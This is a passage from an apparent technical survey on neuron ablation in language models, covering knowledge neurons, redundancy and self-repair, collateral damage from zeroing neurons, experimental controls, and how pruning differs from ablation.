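*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) offers another explanation of why a neuron could appear to hold a fact. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2-small, using 20 prompts about facts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the facts had little in common. When he zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8 percentage points. It rose on 17 prompts, barely changed on two and fell on one.

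Balogh argues that these neurons "route", meaning that they strengthen or weaken answers that attention and earlier layers have already put in the residual stream. Many of them make common words such as "the" and "and" more likely, so removing them allows the model to output the factual answer. These neurons have large gradients because they influence the output, and an attribution method can't distinguish neurons that influence the answer from neurons that store the fact.

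He also tested whether the layer's other neurons, about 3,040, could supply facts by themselves. He added up their contributions on 160 prompts and checked where the right answer ranked. The right answer reached the top ten on 18 prompts, mostly ones with few plausible continuations, such as "300,000 km per". For capitals, it never reached the top ten in 15 attempts, and its median rank was 14,960. Copying the chosen neurons' activations from one country's prompt to another's didn't transfer the capital in any of five attempts.

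The increase after zeroing is puzzling, because a positive attribution score should mean that the neuron raises the probability of the answer. Perhaps the ranking ignored the sign of the scores and included neurons that lower the answer's probability, or perhaps the neurons behave differently when zeroed together. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small, old model. Balogh accepts earlier evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers, and he leaves open whether neurons in BERT store facts. His results are good evidence that the last layer of GPT-2-small doesn't store capitals in a few neurons, but earlier layers could still store them.

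The evidence supports a modest version of localization, in which some small sets of neurons influence a model's recall of a fact far more than random sets do. There is much less evidence that these neurons serve only that fact, or that the model has no other way to produce it.

### Duplicate storage

A fact can survive zeroing because several neurons support it and any one of them is enough. Chen and colleagues call such neurons "degenerate knowledge neurons", borrowing "degenerate" from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job. By their definition, a set of neurons is degenerate if zeroing only some of them hardly changes the probability of the answer, but zeroing all of them lowers it a lot.

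A full search would have to test every subset of a fact's knowledge neurons. Ten neurons have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and each additional neuron roughly doubles the number. Chen and colleagues therefore looked only for pairs:

1. They zeroed each knowledge neuron separately and kept those that had little effect.
2. They zeroed every pair of the remaining neurons.
3. They recorded the pairs that lowered the probability by more than a set threshold.

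They found such pairs of interchangeable neurons in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. A multilingual model might store a fact once per language, which could explain the pairs, so they repeated the search in ordinary BERT and GPT-2 and found pairs there too. They tested only pairs, so they would have missed a fact with three interchangeable neurons, because zeroing any two would leave the third in place.

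Each degenerate neuron may also support other facts, so it isn't necessarily dispensable. Zeroing one might leave the model able to name the capital of Ireland but damage its answer to an unrelated question.

Some duplicates are easier to see in logits than in probabilities. In the earlier example, two neurons each add 10 to Dublin's logit. But in probabilities, whichever neuron the experimenter zeroes first seems to matter much less than the second.

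Shilov and colleagues measured this kind of redundancy for the six neurons behind "an". They kept only these six and a few general neurons active in the layers containing the group, then zeroed every subset of the six. They measured damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal prediction. Zeroing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six intact. Zeroing one particular pair raised it to 0.65, adding a third neuron raised it to 2.20, and zeroing all six raised it to 4.56. They compare this to voting, where losing any one vote may not change the result.

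Not every group has such backups. In the group that copied "Delta" from the text, zeroing one of the seven neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Neither group recalls a fact, so these figures illustrate how redundancy can work among feed-forward neurons but don't measure how common it is for facts.

### Self-repair

A fact can also survive because later layers respond to the ablation. Suppose the first neuron in the example contributes 2.0 to Dublin's logit. Zeroing it should lower the logit from 2.5 to 0.5 and make London the top answer. But suppose the later layers now add 1.2 more to Dublin than they did in the normal run. Dublin's logit ends at

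2.5 − 2.0 + 1.2 = 1.7

and the measured loss is 0.8. With London and Paris still at 1 and 0.5, Dublin keeps a probability of 56%, instead of falling to 27%, and stays the top answer. This is called self-repair, and its size is the difference between the neuron's direct contribution and the measured loss:

self-repair = 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2

The later layers still use their usual weights, so self-repair is different from a fact's recovery through retraining, which changes the weights.

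In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how models recall facts and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to reduce the score of the most likely token. If an ablation lowers that score, these layers reduce it by less, which makes up for part of the loss.

Self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that a model learns not to rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues also found it in models trained without dropout. The compensation was fairly local, since ablating one layer usually affected only a few later ones.

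Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at smaller components and more varied texts. They replaced the output of individual attention heads with output from other texts, and measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Self-repair occurred for many heads, but it was incomplete and noisy, and the amount varied from head to head. They traced part of it to a few "erasure" neurons in feed-forward layers, which normally cancel part of earlier components' output.

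Rescaling accounts for another part. Most models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a contribution often makes the stream's vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including any other support for Dublin.

Both of these studies mainly ablated attention layers and heads, so they are only indirect evidence about feed-forward neurons. Self-repair is likely after a neuron ablation too, because later layers respond the same way to a change in the residual stream whether it came from attention or from a neuron. The amount of repair could still be quite different, because a single neuron usually writes much less to the stream than a whole attention layer does.

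### Does the ablation trigger the repair?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts that compensate for an ablated neuron were already working against it, and that the ablation only releases them. On this account, "repair" is a misleading term because it suggests that something switches on after the damage.

The Dublin example can work this way. Suppose other parts of the model add 1.7 to Dublin's logit, the first neuron adds 2.0, and a later neuron subtracts 0.6 for every 1 that the first neuron adds. In the normal run, Dublin's logit is

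1.7 + 2.0 − 1.2 = 2.5

With the first neuron at zero, the later neuron has nothing to counteract and subtracts nothing, which leaves 1.7. The loss is 0.8, as before. Ahmad and colleagues call the later neuron a counterweight. On this account, zeroing the first neuron doesn't underestimate its importance to the answer, because the neuron added only 0.8 after the counterweight's subtraction.

Zeroing the first neuron can't by itself distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on when that neuron's contribution is lost, since both can add 1.2 in the ablated run. Setting the neuron to intermediate values can help tell them apart. Halving its activation should halve what the counterweight subtracts, from 1.2 to 0.6, while a backup with a threshold would do nothing until the activation fell below that threshold.

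Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the correct verdict's lead. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation (λ = 1) to their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. Their rule is

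contribution = own + γ × λ

where "own" is what the unit contributes at the halfway point, λ = 0, and γ is a fixed number for each unit. A negative γ means that the unit is a counterweight. In the Dublin example, if the first neuron's activation is 2 on the Irish prompt and 0 on the French one, the counterweight contributes −0.6 − 0.6λ. This is −1.2 in the normal run and 0 after the full change.

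Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each of 81 later units, using three values of λ. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 passed on the first neurons' signal. They then used each line to predict two values in between, with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

This is the most direct evidence of self-repair among feed-forward neurons, although the 81 units also include parts of attention layers and other directions in the weights. The straight line held only within the normal range of activations. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose write weights favor or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Judging a statement about Dublin is also a different task from producing its name, so recalled facts could still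 have a backup with a threshold.

An additional run can distinguish self-repair from duplicate storage. The experimenter zeroes the first neuron again while holding the outputs of all later layers at their values from the normal run. In the self-repair example, the counterweight keeps subtracting 1.2, so Dublin loses the full 2.0 logits and falls to 27%. If a duplicate neuron had preserved the answer, holding the later layers fixed would make no difference, because the duplicate was already contributing the same amount in the normal run.

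## What else is damaged, and which controls show it

Zeroing a neuron to weaken one association also weakens any others it supports. In the first section's invented example, a "capital" neuron added 2 to the logits of "Dublin", "Paris" and "Madrid". If a "France" neuron also adds 2 to "Paris", "Lyon" and "French", then "Paris" gets 4 and "Lyon" gets 2 on the prompt "The capital of France is". Zeroing the capital neuron to weaken "Dublin" leaves "Paris" and "Lyon" tied at 2. An attribution score computed on the Irish prompt does not show this, because it measures only the neuron's effect on "Dublin".

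In this example, the damage at least falls on related facts. But a neuron can also respond to patterns with nothing obvious in common, which researchers call polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model with more patterns to store than neurons stores unrelated patterns in the same neurons. These patterns seldom interfere if they rarely occur together.

### Gender stereotypes and gender facts

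Several researchers have tried to remove gender stereotypes, such as the link between "nurse" and "she", by zeroing neurons, which takes no retraining. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether this also damages links that hold by definition, such as the one between "woman" and "she".

The study used integrated gradients to find the neurons that supported stereotyped answers to prompts such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:". It then zeroed the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons and compared the probabilities of three answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender, and a neutral word such as "person" or "they". The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

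| Prompts | Neurons zeroed | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotype | 10 | 63.6% | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| Stereotype | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Fact | 0 | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Fact | 10 | 90.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Fact | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The ablation lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by 21 percentage points, and most of that probability went to neutral words. It also lowered the probability of the correct answer to the factual prompts by 12 points, damage that a study using only the stereotype prompts would miss. The intact model ranked the correct gender first on every factual prompt. With 50 neurons zeroed, it ranked the opposite gender first on 5% of them and the neutral word first on another 5%.

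Measured in percentage points, the ablation damaged the facts less than the stereotypes, but measured by how much likelier the expected gender was than the opposite one, it damaged the facts more. On the factual prompts, the expected gender was 12.8 times as likely as the opposite one before the ablation and 6.5 times as likely after it. On the stereotype prompts, this ratio fell from 2.3 to 2.0. These are ratios of averages, so they may not describe a typical prompt, but they suggest that the ablation made the model less inclined to name any gender and weakened its knowledge of the facts at least as much as its stereotypes.

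Existing bias tests can miss this damage. Veloso and Schütze also used StereoSet, which compares stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentence completions. With 50 neurons zeroed, the stereotyped completion fell from 65.3% to 62.6% and the anti-stereotyped one rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. These changes weren't statistically significant for Llama, but they are in the direction a developer trying to reduce bias would want. StereoSet doesn't measure whether the model still knows that "woman" goes with "she".

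One reason for the overlap is that both kinds of association influence the choice of the same words, so a neuron that makes "she" more or less likely affects both. In Olmo-7B, the other model in the study, one neuron in layer 31 was important for choosing pronouns after names, after words such as "woman" or "sister", and after stereotyped nouns. Its write weights promote "handsome" and "spokesman" and suppress "she", "her" and "woman".

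The overlap extends beyond single neurons. Veloso and Schütze used stereotype prompts to identify a set of connections in Llama, and that set alone reproduced the model's full performance on prompts such as "She identifies as". But their main ablation results don't include random neurons as a control, so zeroing any 50 neurons might cause some of the same damage to facts.

### Neurons that nearly every text depends on

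Some units matter for almost anything a model does. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) call them "keystone neurons" in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers, so their results apply only partly to feed-forward neurons. By this count, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons.

To find the keystone neurons, they:

1. gave the model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability;
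2. averaged the absolute value of each unit's activation over the tokens the model generated;
3. kept the units that were among the most active in their own matrix on all four prompts;
4. zeroed more and more of these units, starting with the most active, until the model collapsed.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 90 units were enough. The table compares them with several controls, using test scores in percent.

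| Intervention | Units | Knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Zero keystone units | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero random units | 90 | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| Zero units with large weights | 90 | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
| Zero random units | 14,272 | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Zero random units | 144,064 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
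| Replace keystone units with random ones from the same layer and matrix | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of units zeroed doesn't explain the collapse, because it took 1,600 times as many random units to bring every score to zero. Ji and colleagues also zeroed random units from one type of matrix at a time, in case some types are especially fragile, and this did little harm. To test whether the size of a unit's weights explains its importance, they zeroed the units with the largest weights. Weight size explains only a small part of that importance in Llama, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this control cut the mathematics score from 75% to 11%, so large weights could account for much of the damage there.

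Ji and colleagues' replacement experiment addresses the objection that zero is an unfamiliar value. They replaced each keystone unit with an ordinary unit from the same layer and matrix, and the model still collapsed. It also collapsed when they held the keystone units at their average activation, or at their activation on the first generated token. They conclude that the model needs the keystone units' exact values at each token.

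Another possible explanation is that the keystone units help produce the extremely large values that many models have in the first token's residual stream. An average taken over generated tokens would then be far too small at that token. Repeating the ablation with the first token left unchanged would test this.

A score of zero on MMLU, the knowledge test, probably means that the model no longer produced a usable answer, since guessing alone would give about 25%. The results for Qwen3-8B support this interpretation. Zeroing 126 keystone units reduced all four test scores to zero, but perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 on web text and from 15.7 to 23.7 on Wikipedia text. A model that had lost all its abilities couldn't predict ordinary text that well. In most of the other models, perplexity rose far more.

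The keystone units don't seem to depend on the choice of prompts. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the sets they found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overlapped by 97% on average. The lowest average overlap for any model was 74%.

In research on stored facts, an experimenter may mistakenly include a keystone unit among the neurons chosen for a fact. Setting those neurons to zero would then stop the model from answering "Dublin", but also from answering almost any other question. This is most likely when the experimenter picks the neurons that fire most, since keystone units are among the most active on every prompt. Subtracting the activations on a contrasting prompt should exclude most keystone units, because they fire at similar levels on both prompts.

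### Damage that stays within one kind of task

Other ablations have much narrower effects. In the experiment by Han and colleagues described earlier, ablating the neurons chosen for one task mainly harmed other tasks of the same kind. Over all 46 tasks, the average drop in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was 24.0 percentage points within a kind and 2.1 points across kinds. (The 18.3 points given earlier is an average of the four kinds of task. The higher figure probably gives more weight to formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and the largest drops.)

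These figures come from counterfactual ablation. Zero ablation did less damage to tasks of the same kind, and it lowered accuracy on other kinds by 0.6 to 0.7 points. It still hurt tasks of the same kind more than others, but for social reasoning the difference was only 1.5 points against 0.6.

The design also provides a stricter control than random neurons do. Most random neurons have little effect on any given prompt, so a chosen set can easily do more damage than a random one. In this experiment, the arithmetic and grammar sets were the same size, and the neurons in both had high attribution scores for some task, so the difference in damage must come from which tasks they support.

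Across the six models in the study, language neurons were the most selective. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. In the models' written answers, ablating language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left the reasoning mostly correct, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

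Han and colleagues describe an earlier study of language neurons, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025), which used a method from brain imaging to locate units by comparing their responses to two kinds of input. The units it found were necessary for language tasks, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Han and colleagues used attribution scores that also account for a unit's effect on the answer, which may be why they found clearer divisions within reasoning.

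An ablation that affects only one kind of task is much less selective than one that affects only one fact. For someone trying to remove one ability, the 24-point drop is a side effect, because it occurred on tasks that weren't used to choose the neurons. Even if a model stored facts in their own region, ablating neurons there to remove one fact could damage thousands of others.

Damaged language models can be loosely compared to people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, often from a stroke. Two studies by Wang and others (2025 and 2026) reported that damaged models reproduce some of its types. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* compared the outputs of damaged models with 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia, using the same list of symptoms for both. Some damaged models resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, but the mix of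 symptoms and their overall frequency were very different from those in people. The resemblance in behavior doesn't show that a model and a brain divide up language in the same way.

### Whether most neurons have one job

In October 2026, researchers began arguing publicly about how many jobs a typical neuron has. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

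In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. The newsletter thezvi warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

He thinks neurons that seem to mix unrelated things grow offshoots during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In other cases, the things turn out to be related. thezvi quotes his account of a neuron that fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

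Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since it may play a different role when it fires with certain others. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

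The two views suggest different side effects from zeroing a neuron. If Cammarata is right, most of the damage should be on texts related to the neuron's main function, so an experimenter could predict it from a good description of the neuron. Zeroing a neuron for Irish places might impair predictions of "Cork" and "Galway" but should not affect predictions of the chemical symbol for gold. If many neurons are polysemantic in the stronger sense, some of the damage should be on texts unrelated to the description, and only a broad set of tests would find it.

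In practice, the predictions can be hard to tell apart. Zeroing the "iy" neuron would presumably make "do it yourself" less likely. On Cammarata's definition, this is damage to an offshoot of the neuron's one job, while on a stricter definition it is damage to a second job. The gender neurons raise the same problem, since "nurse" and "woman" are both related to gender. Zeroing a neuron with a single job can also have wide side effects if that job is common, such as making the next word plural.

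Zeroing a neuron removes both of its poles, the positive activations and the negative ones. If each pole has one clear function but the two functions are unrelated, the model loses both. The share of neurons that an experimenter can zero without unrelated damage may therefore be lower than the share of poles with a single function.

Arora and colleagues found that describing a task takes no more neurons than learned features, which makes neurons look like reasonable units to study. But this doesn't show how many tasks each neuron serves. A direct test would be to write down what a neuron does, predict which texts the model will handle worse without it, and then zero it. The test should include texts on which the neuron fires only weakly, because a description based on its strongest examples is most likely to miss those.

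### The controls a sound study needs

Suppose zeroing 20 neurons makes "Dublin" less likely after "The capital of Ireland is". The table lists what further tests should show if the neurons support only this fact, all capitals, all facts about Ireland, or nearly all text.

| Test | Only this fact | All capitals | All facts about Ireland | Nearly all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ireland's capital city is called" | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
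| "The capital of France is" | Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged | Worse |
| "The currency of Ireland is" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | Worse |
| "The chemical symbol for gold is" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged | Nearly unchanged | Much higher |

The original prompt can't distinguish any of these cases, since "Dublin" becomes less likely in all four.

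One control is to zero random neurons from the same layers as the chosen ones, because layers differ in how much damage they can tolerate. If 12 of the chosen neurons are in layer 20 and 8 are in layer 22, each random set should have the same split. Many random sets are needed because some do real harm. In the keystone study, zeroing 126 random units in Qwen3-8B left general knowledge intact but lowered the mathematics score from 94% to 64%. If the chosen neurons were no different from random ones, the probability that they would do more damage than each of 99 random sets would be 1 in 100. A stricter comparison uses neurons picked by the same method for a different fact, since those are also known to influence an answer.

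Before ablation, the model should be about as confident of the unrelated control facts as of the target fact, because a very confident answer's logit can fall just as far while its probability barely changes. Reporting changes in logits as well as probabilities makes such a loss visible. It also makes sense to include facts close to the target, such as other capitals and other facts about Ireland, because an average over distant facts can hide damage to the nearest ones.

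Perplexity on ordinary text is a quick check for broad damage. But Qwen3-8B's perplexity rose only moderately when its test scores fell to zero, so the experimenter should also have the model write complete answers to a few unrelated questions.

The experimenter should choose the neurons with one group of wordings and test them with another, because otherwise the result may look more general than it is. The test wordings should include a reversed form, as in the tests by Niu and colleagues. Here, that means giving Dublin and asking for the country.

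To draw a **dose curve**, the experimenter repeats the whole experiment with, say, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 neurons and plots the damage to the target fact alongside the damage to everything else. If general text suddenly gets much worse between 20 and 50 neurons, the larger set may include a keystone unit, and the experimenter can look for it among the 30 neurons added. The curve also allows a fairer comparison of methods for choosing neurons. Ten neurons from one method may do far more damage than ten from another, so it is better to compare side effects at the point where each method has halved the probability of "Dublin".

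## How ablation differs from pruning

Pruning permanently removes weights or neurons from a trained model, usually to make it smaller or faster. Developers want the pruned model to work as well as the original, so they remove the parts that matter least. An ablation experiment usually targets parts that seem to matter, because the damage shows what they contribute. Pruning has succeeded if the model performs as well as before, while the same result in an ablation experiment suggests that the model didn't need those neurons on the texts tested.

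In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) formulate pruning as a constrained minimization, where the goal is to find the weights that give the lowest prediction error with at most k of them nonzero. A model's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero. Nobody can test every choice of k weights among billions, so pruning methods score each weight or neuron and remove those with the lowest scores.

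### Single weights and whole neurons

Unstructured pruning can remove any single weight, so a neuron may lose some of its write weights and keep others. This preserves accuracy relatively well, but the matrix keeps its shape, and ordinary software stores zeros and multiplies by them like any other numbers. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, measured a speed-up of only about 1.2 times from unstructured pruning. Using software written for sparse matrices, Jang and colleagues made LLaMA-2-7B generate text 3.2 times as fast, in less than a sixth of the memory, after zeroing 95% of its weights.

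Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. To remove a neuron, a developer deletes its read weights (both vectors, if it is gated) and its write weights from their matrices. Martra (2025) pruned Llama-3.2-3B this way in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*. The model has 8,192 gated neurons per layer and a residual stream of 3,072 numbers, so each neuron has two read vectors and one write vector, or 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 weights. Removing 10% of the neurons leaves 7,373 per layer, and the smaller matrices run without special software.

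Shrinking the matrices doesn't always make a model faster. When Martra removed 40% of the neurons from the one-billion-parameter version, the pruned model used 17% less energy per token but took 13% longer to answer a single request.

The 2:4 pattern is a compromise between the two kinds of pruning. Two of every four neighboring weights are zero, which some graphics processors can take advantage of.

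### Scoring what to remove

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, its distance from zero. A small weight can still matter a lot if the model's error is very sensitive to it. Optimal Brain Damage, a method that Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published in 1989, takes this sensitivity into account. If a weight changes by Δw, the error changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ g × Δw + ½ × h × (Δw)²

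where g is the gradient and h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the gradient changes as the weight moves. Training has already brought the gradient close to zero, so the first term drops out. Removing the weight means Δw = −w, which gives

score = ½ × h × w²

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 scores 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 scores 0.5. Pruning by magnitude would remove the weight of 0.5 first, while pruning by this score would start with the weight of 2.

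Calculating the curvature for billions of weights takes a lot of compute. Jang and colleagues avoid this by using the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps for each weight.

Wanda, a popular method for language models, needs no gradients. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, describe its score as the weight's magnitude times the size of the input it multiplies. To see why this makes sense, suppose the input has the values x₁ to xₙ on n sample texts. Removing the weight changes the output it feeds into by w × xᵢ on text i. The sum of the squared changes is

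w² × (x₁² + … + xₙ²) = (|w| × ‖x‖)²

where ‖x‖, the size of the input, is the square root of the sum in brackets. The expression on the right is the square of Wanda's score. It is also what the curvature formula gives if we replace the model's prediction error with the squared change in this one output. Wanda therefore measures how much an output changes, but not whether later layers make any use of it.

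A score that works well for single weights may not work for whole units. The comparison by Eswar and colleagues showed this for weight times input size. Martra tried four ways of scoring neurons by their weights alone. With three of them, removing 10% of the neurons from Llama-3.2-1B wrecked the model. The fourth takes the difference between the largest and smallest weight in each of the neuron's two vectors of read weights, then adds the two differences. With this score, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 11.6 to 17.5.

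Developers can also retrain the weights that remain. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B after Jang and colleagues removed 70% of its weights. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.5. The SparseGPT method adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes.

| Method | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 44,000 | 7.7 |
| Wanda | 69.9 | 8.1 |
| SparseGPT | 26.0 | 7.7 |

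The choice of pruning method matters a great deal without retraining, but retraining nearly eliminates the difference at this sparsity. Jang and colleagues reached a perplexity of 7.5 by pruning gradually during training. They pruned faster at first, so by halfway through the pruning phase they had removed seven-eighths of the weights they planned to remove. Their model still had a perplexity of 13.5 with 95% of its weights removed. Retraining would defeat the purpose of an ablation experiment because it lets the model compensate for what was removed.

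### Masks, zeroed weights and deleted neurons

Masking a neuron at run time, setting its weights to zero and removing it from the weight matrices all produce the same outputs as one another, but the resulting models differ in other ways.

| Intervention | Output now | File size | Can it be undone from the file alone? | Under later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time mask on the activation | Lacks the neuron's contribution | Same | Yes | Weights stay as they were, apart from any weight decay |
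| Write weights set to zero | Lacks the neuron's contribution | Same | No | Write weights can regrow |
| Read weights, offset and write weights set to zero | Lacks the neuron's contribution | Same | No | Neuron stays dead |
| Neuron cut out of the matrices | Lacks the neuron's contribution | Smaller | No | No weights left to train |

The last column follows from the gradients. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, or to a quantity computed from recent gradients. Write the neuron's contribution as m × a × w, where m is the mask (1 normally, 0 under ablation) and a = f(r·x + b). Let δ be the error signal, the vector that tells how the prediction error would change if each number in the block's output increased slightly. On one token, the chain rule gives

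gradient of w = m × a × δ

gradient of r = m × (δ·w) × f′(r·x + b) × x

where f′ is the slope of the activation function. The gradient of b is the same as that of r without the final x.

Under a mask, m is 0, so all these gradients are zero and the weights stay as they were, with two exceptions. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step regardless of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a masked weight loses about 10% of its size over 10,000 steps. Also, if the experimenter adds the mask in the middle of training, an optimizer with momentum may keep moving the weights for a while.

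**With only the write weights at zero** and no mask, the neuron still fires, and the gradient of w is a × δ. In the three-neuron example, the first neuron has an activation of 2 on "The capital of Ireland is". Without its write weights, the model gives Dublin 27%, London 45% and Paris 27%. For the usual training error, the error signal at the logits is the vector of probabilities minus 1 for the correct word:

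δ = (0.27 − 1, 0.45, 0.27) = (−0.73, 0.45, 0.27)

The gradient of w is twice this vector. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of the gradient, so the write weights go from (0, 0, 0) to about (0.15, −0.09, −0.05). This change alone raises the probability of Dublin from 27% to 37%. The read weights don't change on this first step, because δ·w is zero while w is zero, but they can change from the second step on. The write weights won't necessarily return to their old values of (1, 0, 0), since they grow in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new training texts.

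If a neuron's read weights r, offset b and write weights w are all zero, its activation a is f(0), which is 0 for the usual activation functions f. The gradient of w is then zero because a is zero, and the gradients of r and b are zero because w is zero. Training on any text therefore leaves all three at zero, even with weight decay. The same holds for gated neurons.

Zeroing only the read weights r and the offset makes the gradient of the write weights w zero, but the gradient of r depends on the slope of f at 0. GELU and SiLU have a slope of one half there, so training can make the read weights of an ungated neuron nonzero again. PyTorch treats ReLU's slope at 0 as zero, so a ReLU neuron stays dead even though its write weights are intact.

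Developers who retrain a pruned model need to keep the removed weights at zero. Jang and colleagues do this by multiplying the weights by a mask throughout training. Some other methods let removed weights return if they prove useful.

### Pruning to remove an ability

Pochinkov and Schoots use pruning for the opposite of its usual purpose. Their "selective pruning" is an ablation made permanent: it removes the neurons that matter more to an unwanted ability than to everything else. It needs a forget set, which consists of texts that call for the unwanted ability, and a retain set of texts that the model should still handle well. For feed-forward neurons, they mainly used the score

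score = (average |a| on the forget set) / (average |a| on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average of 0.8 on program code and 0.1 on other text scores about 8. One with an average of 3 on both scores about 1, so it stays in the model longer even though it fires more strongly on code.

In one study, researchers removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, partly because other parts of a model can compensate for removed neurons. In OPT-6.7B, an older open model, they could reduce accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. When they reduced accuracy on code by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. Removing the ability to write Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, which suggests that Python and the other languages share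 many neurons.

How selectively pruning removes an ability also depends on the model. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text was 60 percentage points. When they pruned attention units, it was 28 points. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest gap was about 46 points with either method. OPT's developers trained it with dropout, and Pythia's didn't. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make neurons more redundant and therefore harder to separate, but the result suggests that it makes them more specialized. The two models differ in other ways too, so dropout may not be the cause.

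The experiment zeroed each removed neuron's read weights, offset and write weights together, so retraining can't restore those neurons. Other neurons could still learn the lost ability, but the experiment didn't test whether retraining would bring it back.

### How much pruning a model's facts can survive

Ordinary pruning often removes facts, though it isn't meant to, and the loss may not show up in broad tests. In *Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization* (Zhou, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA-3 8B scored an average of 70.8% on eight tasks before pruning and 63.3% after Wanda had removed half of its weights.

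Shrinking a language model tends to impair its recall of facts before its ability to use information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that recall dropped significantly once they cut a model's size by more than 30%, while the model could still use information in its prompt after a cut of 60% to 70%. The result was similar whether they pruned a model or trained a smaller one from the start.

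Kodathala and Vunnam tested recall in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with 20,358 trivia questions from FreebaseQA. They pruned by magnitude in two fixed patterns and compared these with an adaptive method, in which another language model decided step by step which layers to prune. The adaptive method chose weights by Wanda's score and undid any step that raised perplexity by more than 15%. They did not retrain any of the models.

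| Pruning | Weights removed | Trivia | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.6% | 77.4% | 9.7 |
| 4 of every 8 | 42% | 1.3% | 36.3% | 60.7 |
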